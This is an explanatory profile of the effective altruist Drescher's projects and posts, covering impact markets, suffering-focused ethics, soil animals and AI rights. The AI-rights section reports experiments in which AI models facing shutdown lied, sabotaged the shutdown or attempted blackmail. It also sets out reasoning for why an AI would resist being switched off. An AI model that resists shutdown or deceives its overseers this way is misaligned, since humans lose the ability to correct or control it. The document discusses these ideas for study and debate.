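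In December 2023 Drescher reported that GiveWiki covered past donations from 220 donors to 88 projects. Much of this data came from public sources, from which Drescher had imported grants by Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other large funders. Only 36 donors had supplied their own histories. GoodX had meant to find the small projects that professional grantmakers miss, but the three highest-ranked donors were the investor Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund. As a result, the top three recommendations (FAR AI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center) mostly reflected what professional grantmakers already liked, as Drescher acknowledged.

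Drescher doesn't seem to have published a total for the money GiveWiki moved. GoodX may have had some data, because donors who registered a gift could name the platform's ranking as the reason for it. The best evidence is discouraging. In a later comment, Drescher estimated that they had contacted more than 500 people over a year and collected about 50 expressions of interest. Only five of those people answered a feedback survey, and none of the five had ended up using the platform. Some of the other 45 may have used it, but it's unlikely that many did.

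### What happened after 2023

Drescher was "quite sad" that GiveWiki hadn't caught on. They thought there were too few AI safety donors, and that those donors already knew of enough good projects through their own contacts. This is plausible, since a donor with $10,000 to give and three friends who need it has little use for a ranking. Drescher also admitted that nobody on the team was a marketing person. They planned to keep the site running in case AI safety became more popular or another billionaire started funding it.

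Manifund, a nonprofit that grew out of Manifold Markets and aimed to create impact markets, also had trouble. Manifund wrote in its 2026 retrospective, *What happened to impact markets*, that its plan to prove the idea through small tests "didn't pan out" because the benefits at that scale weren't worth the complication. People with the skills of a good startup investor are scarce, and coordinating them takes a lot of work. Manifund still considers impact markets the best way known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. But it now thinks charitable founders could get many of the benefits by starting ordinary companies or public benefit corporations, whose shares investors can buy under established law. GoodX was a company of that kind, but how much investment it raised isn't known.

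Neither GoodX nor GiveWiki is known to have announced that it was closing, and it is unclear whether the company still exists. In 2026 Drescher still wanted to fund projects retroactively.

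## What Drescher's posts argue, from 2020 to 2026

Drescher writes on the EA Forum, on LessWrong and on a blog called Impartial Priorities. They usually link to the blog's posts from the Forum. The oldest easily found Telofy post on the Forum is the April 2015 notice for the Berlin meetup. Apart from the posts on impact markets, Drescher's views are easiest to follow from 2020 on, when they began posting short notes. They write full posts in bursts, such as four within four days in August 2025 and a five-part series over two weeks in April and May 2026.

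Readers have been lukewarm about the posts. According to the post list in an older profile of Drescher's, the most popular August 2025 post scored 30 points, and a guide to donating for people in Gaza scored −23. The short May 2026 note about avoiding EA jobs scored 35, more than any full post since August 2025 with a known score.

### Ethics

In April 2020, Drescher found it "disconcerting" that many very smart people in effective altruism concentrated so much on near-term effects. Drescher leaned towards longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future. One defence of near-term work uses a bounded utility function, in which extra welfare counts for less and less as the total nears a ceiling. Drescher granted that this avoids some well-known puzzles, such as tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominating every decision, but didn't know how anyone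 should choose the ceiling. If it is high enough, the function is almost a straight line for the next thousand years, and longtermist work may still be the better choice.

In June 2020 Drescher wrote a note about cooperation. Effective altruists favour neglected problems, and Scott Behmer had argued in an essay that this amounts to free riding, because they leave climate change to other people and spend their own money elsewhere. Drescher had thought of neglectedness as an easy way for people with similar goals to divide up the work. The right description depends on whether climate activists, if they knew more, would be glad to see the money go elsewhere. Drescher thought neither description was exactly true.

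Drescher also asked, but did not answer, how altruists should bargain for beings who can't bargain for themselves. If only the altruists' own power counts, animals with few advocates get little, but if the number of beings they represent counts, people can gain influence by pretending to care about enormous populations.

By August 2024 Drescher had a personal system, which they described as a pyramid. The top level is a measure of success that includes all the suffering and frustrated preferences in the history of the world. The middle level is a mission, such as reducing suffering. The bottom level consists of everyday principles, which must be quick to apply, easy to explain, legal and bearable for a lifetime, and must not provoke overwhelming opposition. Drescher expected this level to be messy because it results from negotiation with everybody else's preferences.

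Moral trade, or compromise between people with different values, belongs at this bottom level, as does evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The idea behind ECL is that a large enough universe contains many distant agents who reason much as we do. Our choosing to cooperate is evidence that they do too, which gives us a reason to cooperate even though we will never meet them. Drescher applied this to goals they consider neutral. It may be worth helping people with such goals here, where it is easy, because similar agents elsewhere may then help with Drescher's goals where that is easy.

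The note includes donations as one of its examples. Drescher called them "total anarchy", since nobody retaliates against an ordinary donor for choosing an odd charity. Donors can aim directly at their own goals, although ECL might recommend something else. This may be part of the appeal of earning to give, which leaves a person unusually free to act on an unpopular view. The system is less helpful when a principle conflicts with the mission, because Drescher gives no rule for deciding which should take priority.

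Drescher's concern for suffering is clear in the top two levels, and clearer in a conversation with the AI model Claude that they posted in November 2023. The vision of the future they found most inspiring was the "hedonistic imperative", the philosopher David Pearce's proposal to remove the biological causes of suffering in all sentient beings. They didn't trust moral progress to achieve this. For all they knew, moral progress was a social contract among those who contribute to a civilisation, which would leave out beings who can suffer but can't contribute.

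In a 2026 comment, Drescher dated their break with classical utilitarianism, which weighs happiness against suffering, to about 2013 or 2014, before they raised money for malaria nets. Since then, they had looked for common ground among as many moral views as possible, and thought it was that suffering is bad. A commenter objected that people agree just as widely that happiness is good, and compared Drescher's approach to running a business by cutting costs without regard for revenue. The objection is a good one, because nearly everybody wants less suffering, but far fewer would leave happiness out when deciding whether a life should begin.

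### Legal rights for AI systems

In *Beyond Control*, Drescher (2025) argued that humans should give advanced AI systems some legal rights to keep humans safe. The post, which also ran on LessWrong, mostly summarizes an argument by two legal scholars, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a paper that circulated before a law review published it. Salib and Goldstein expect that AI systems able to carry out long-term plans will by default have goals that humans don't want.

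The argument begins with a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Humans want to shut down an AI that spends resources on the wrong goals. The AI can foresee this and can't achieve its goals if it no longer exists, so it has a reason to resist. Each side then has a reason to strike first. Drescher pointed to experiments in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic, threatened with shutdown or replacement, lied, sabotaged the shutdown or attempted blackmail.

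Legal duties don't solve the problem, because a fine wouldn't deter an AI that already expects deletion. A right not to be switched off doesn't work well either. Humans lose something with everything it gives the AI, so the AI would doubt that they would keep the promise.

The proposal is instead to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then trade a cancer cure for computing power. If both sides expect many such trades, each has more to gain from peace than from attacking. Property also gives the AI something to lose, so fines begin to deter it.

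Drescher responded to the objection that we don't give thieves a right to stolen goods just because they can steal, saying that the state is much stronger than thieves and might have to bargain if it weren't. Drescher also argued on moral grounds that if satisfying preferences is what matters, it is arbitrary to favour human preferences over those of a sophisticated AI. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, the EA Forum post Drescher cited for this, also makes the practical case that rights would reduce the incentive for AI systems to deceive people.

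The best objection in the comments was that property rights are no more credible than a right not to be switched off. If AI systems became very rich, humans could pass a law to confiscate their money. Drescher answered that the scholars had modelled this, and had thought that after 1,661 rounds of trade humans would have gained so much that confiscation would be self-defeating.

This answer is incomplete because the prospect of future trade, rather than wealth from past trade, keeps the peace in a repeated game. Suppose trade is worth 10 a year to humans, and they value each year's trade at 95% of the previous year's. All future trade is then worth 190 today. Humans will leave the AI's property alone while it is worth 100, but not once it is worth 300, unless trade has grown too. The example also treats humanity as one patient player, but real governments have elections to win. The proposal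 could still make conflict less likely if trade grows about as fast as the AI's wealth.

### Soil animals and superintelligence

In *Welfare Biology and AI* (2026), Drescher applied suffering-focused ethics to the smallest and most numerous animals. The soil contains about 4.89 × 10²⁰ nematodes (tiny worms), or roughly 60 billion per human, and about 10¹⁹ arthropods, mostly mites and springtails.

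*Welfare Biology and AI* opens with a quiz on the ethical premises, and Drescher gives their own answers. They feel closest to antifrustrationism, the view that it is bad to create a being whose preferences will go unmet, but that nobody is obliged to create happy ones. They are unsure whether invertebrates feel anything and use probabilities of sentience similar to those of the research group Rethink Priorities: about 7% for nematodes, 30% for mites and springtails, and at least 50% for ants. Multiplying these probabilities by the populations gives an expected 3 × 10¹⁹ sentient nematodes and about 3 × 10¹⁸ sentient mites and springtails. So nematodes still dominate by a factor of ten, unless their experiences are much fainter.

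Most of these animals have huge numbers of offspring, nearly all of which die young. Drescher therefore wants fewer of them to be born, and the second part of the series explains why pesticides are a bad way to achieve this. If the food supply halves, fewer animals are born and fewer die. If poison halves the population but the food supply stays the same, the survivors have plenty to eat and keep breeding, and the poison keeps killing their young. The population is smaller, but more animals die each year.

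Drescher focused mainly on land use, since cropland seemed to hold far fewer soil animals than forest. They relied on Vasco Grilo, whose *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* (2025) argues that effects on wild animals drive the impact of most interventions. On this reasoning, GiveWell's top charities do much of their good unintentionally, because saving human lives increases the demand for food, and each dollar adds about 137 square metres of cropland for a year. Drescher had raised money for one of those charities in 2015 for much simpler reasons.

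Grilo himself made the most damaging criticism. He commented that these charities' effect on soil animals could be anywhere from about a hundred-thousandth of to 10 billion times their effect on humans, depending on how welfare varies with the number of neurons. He recommended research rather than pursuing whichever land use seemed best. He also said that cropland probably has fewer arthropods, but that he had little idea whether it has fewer nematodes, which are the great majority of soil animals. Drescher added Grilo's corrections and conceded that the lever might not be robust if nematode numbers are similar across habitats.

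Other readers questioned whether these animals' lives are bad. One pointed out that Yew-Kwang Ng, the economist who founded welfare biology, had later helped to correct his original argument that suffering probably dominates in nature. Drescher replied that even a positive total wouldn't persuade them to favour creating lives so recklessly. Another reader asked whether Drescher would use a weapon that instantly ended all life. Drescher said they were glad they would never face that decision, and that if they did, they would probably start a think tank to work it out. They wrote that the decisions we really face are more like whether to have as many children as possible, and that their answer to those is always no.

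That answer shows that the recommendations depend little on evidence about nematodes' happiness. Someone who thinks good lives can outweigh bad ones has no reason to accept the recommendations until that evidence exists. But Drescher's first choice was research into soil animals, which makes sense whether or not good lives can outweigh bad ones. Drescher's favourite direct intervention, wiping out the New World screwworm across South America, also has a stronger case than the cropland argument. The larvae of this fly eat mammals alive, and nearly all infested wild animals die if untreated.

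The fourth part is more speculative. Drescher suggested that nematodes may feel pain without the suffering that comes from having a self, and that bees and ants, with their social roles, may be worse off than flies. Drescher drew on accounts by advanced meditators and by a diagnosed psychopath. A reader answered that a headache or a stubbed toe is awful even when you aren't thinking about yourself. This fits Drescher's model, in which pain without a self is still bad, but nobody knows how much worse a self makes it.

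In the last part, Drescher argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, could make all of this irrelevant. Such an AI might build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors around the sun. Drescher cited a 2013 study in which machines take Mercury apart for material in 31 years. A complete swarm would leave Earth dark and frozen. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up only about 0.004% of the energy, so our survival would depend on whether the AI cared enough to leave one.

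The swarm could also power simulations of evolution, perhaps to predict what other civilisations and their AI systems would value. Drescher estimated the cost as follows:

1. Animals on Earth have about 10²⁵ neurons at any moment. Over 500 million years, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds, that makes 1.6 × 10⁴¹ neuron-seconds.
2. A detailed simulation needs about 10⁷ operations per neuron-second, or 1.6 × 10⁴⁸ in total.
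3. The swarm could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so one run would take 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, just under three weeks.

A million runs would take about 50,000 years and contain as much animal life as 500 trillion years on Earth. If simulated animals can suffer, this would be an s-risk on a scale that is hard to imagine. Drescher called these figures the high end. An AI interested only in a civilisation's values could simulate a few thousand minds in detail and fake the rest.

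This also makes the bargain in *Beyond Control* look less safe. Drescher's imagined AI trades its cancer cure for computing power, which these simulations would need, and peace between humans and AI systems wouldn't protect the animals in the simulations.

Drescher concluded that the AI's values matter more than any other factor in the series, and hoped that ECL would help. An AI that cooperates with distant AI systems it can never contact has to guess which compromise they would all accept. Simple, widely shared values are the easiest to guess. Drescher thought "don't create new suffering" was a good candidate, because learning systems avoid their own negative rewards, and AI trained on human writing may pick up human empathy. An AI that expected its partners to hold this value would expect them to dislike simulations full of suffering, so it would have a reason not to run any.

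This is ingenious, but the step from avoiding one's own suffering to caring about everyone's is weak. Earlier in the same post, Drescher wrote that humans know about the suffering of 8 billion people but care about perhaps 10 to 100 of them. An AI that learned its empathy from us might be just as selective. Many of the distant partners might also want to create happy beings, and a compromise would have to offer them something. Drescher acknowledged that different theories of bargaining give different results and claimed only that their own candidate was plausible.

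Drescher's practical advice, which relies on much less theory, was to support research on s-risks, bring invertebrates and digital minds into discussions of AI policy, and keep funding near-term work in case superintelligence comes late or nobody can influence it.

### The mental health chatbot

Between the essay on AI rights and this series, Drescher was developing a chatbot. In the profile from that time, Drescher described it as built on Google's Gemini and said people would reach it through ordinary messaging apps. It was meant to help people who faced years-long waiting lists or had conditions that almost nobody treats.

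In December 2025 they published a framework for choosing whom to help first. Mental health care is scarcest in the poorest countries, which have about 1 mental health worker per 100,000 people, compared with about 67 in rich countries. The team compared more than 15 groups of conditions on over 20 criteria, including safety, need, the languages the team spoke and how well a chatbot could deliver the treatment. They ruled out emergencies such as active psychosis and acute suicidality, where an unsupervised chatbot could do serious harm.

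The most unusual criterion came from an essay Drescher posted that August on "the cycle of trauma and tyranny". Drescher argued that war traumatises parents, who then raise insecure children. Insecure people are more likely to seek power or follow dictators, and dictators start wars, so treating one generation might protect the next. This criterion put post-traumatic stress in war zones, mental health around childbirth, and certain personality disorders at the top of the list.

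The ranking relies heavily on this theory. Severe personality disorders are a poor fit for AI by the framework's own standards, and they made the top group largely because of their supposed link to tyranny. Each step in the cycle may be true on average, but a chatbot could still have almost no effect on the number of dictators. The case for treating trauma where there are no therapists is strong even without the theory. Drescher called the findings preliminary and said that the regional ratings drew heavily on AI. The Forum post received no comments in its first five months, and the chatbot is not known to have been released.

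### Whether to apply for EA jobs

Drescher's May 2026 note rests on two main reasons for avoiding EA jobs, the risk of displacing someone better and the value of earning to give, which are easier to judge separately. The effect of taking a charity job, compared with leaving it to the next candidate, is roughly:

(value of your work − value of the other candidate's work) + (good the other candidate does elsewhere − good you would have done elsewhere)

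Suppose you would do $200,000 worth of good a year in the job and the other candidate would do $210,000. Without the job, you would donate $40,000 and they would donate $10,000. Taking the job then does $40,000 of harm: $10,000 because you are worse at it, and $30,000 in lost donations.

The first part of that loss is the doubtful one, because you get the job only if the employer prefers you, and a halfway competent employer picks the better candidate more often than not. Applying gives the employer one more person to compare and doesn't displace anyone by itself. Drescher came close to this point in 2026, writing that they and the employer each know things the other doesn't and should ideally decide together. They had also been comparing themselves with Carl Shulman, a researcher they admire, and noted that there aren't enough people like him to fill every post.

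The argument for earning to give is stronger. If the employer is right and the other candidate would do only $180,000 worth of good, taking the job still loses $10,000 overall, because your $20,000 advantage is smaller than the lost donations. But if there is no acceptable second candidate, the charity gains $200,000 of work and loses $40,000 in donations. Whether to take the job therefore depends mainly on how scarce good candidates are, and a general habit of not applying can't be right for every job.

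Drescher's argument about applicants who lie is one of the weaker reasons they gave for changing their mind, since they thought such people were rare and their friends had caught the ones they knew of. Drescher had already made a better argument in the August 2024 note on ethics, where they suggested training very conscientious people to accept responsibility, because otherwise powerful positions go to people who don't worry about doing harm.

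### Three missions for AI safety funding

According to Drescher's newest profile, Drescher now wants grantmaking work with three aims. The first is to increase the "surface area" of AI safety, presumably by getting more people to try more approaches. The second is to support ideas for better coordination between countries and between AI systems during a "multipolar takeoff", in which several developers advance quickly and none dominates. The third is to put AI safety funders and other decision-makers in a better strategic position during such a takeoff.

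The second mission follows most directly from the posts on AI rights and ECL, which are both about how agents with different goals can avoid fighting. None of the three missions mentions suffering or animals, though Drescher's job search also covers AI and animals. Drescher wants to pursue the missions by incubating new projects, making research grants and paying for good work after it is done.
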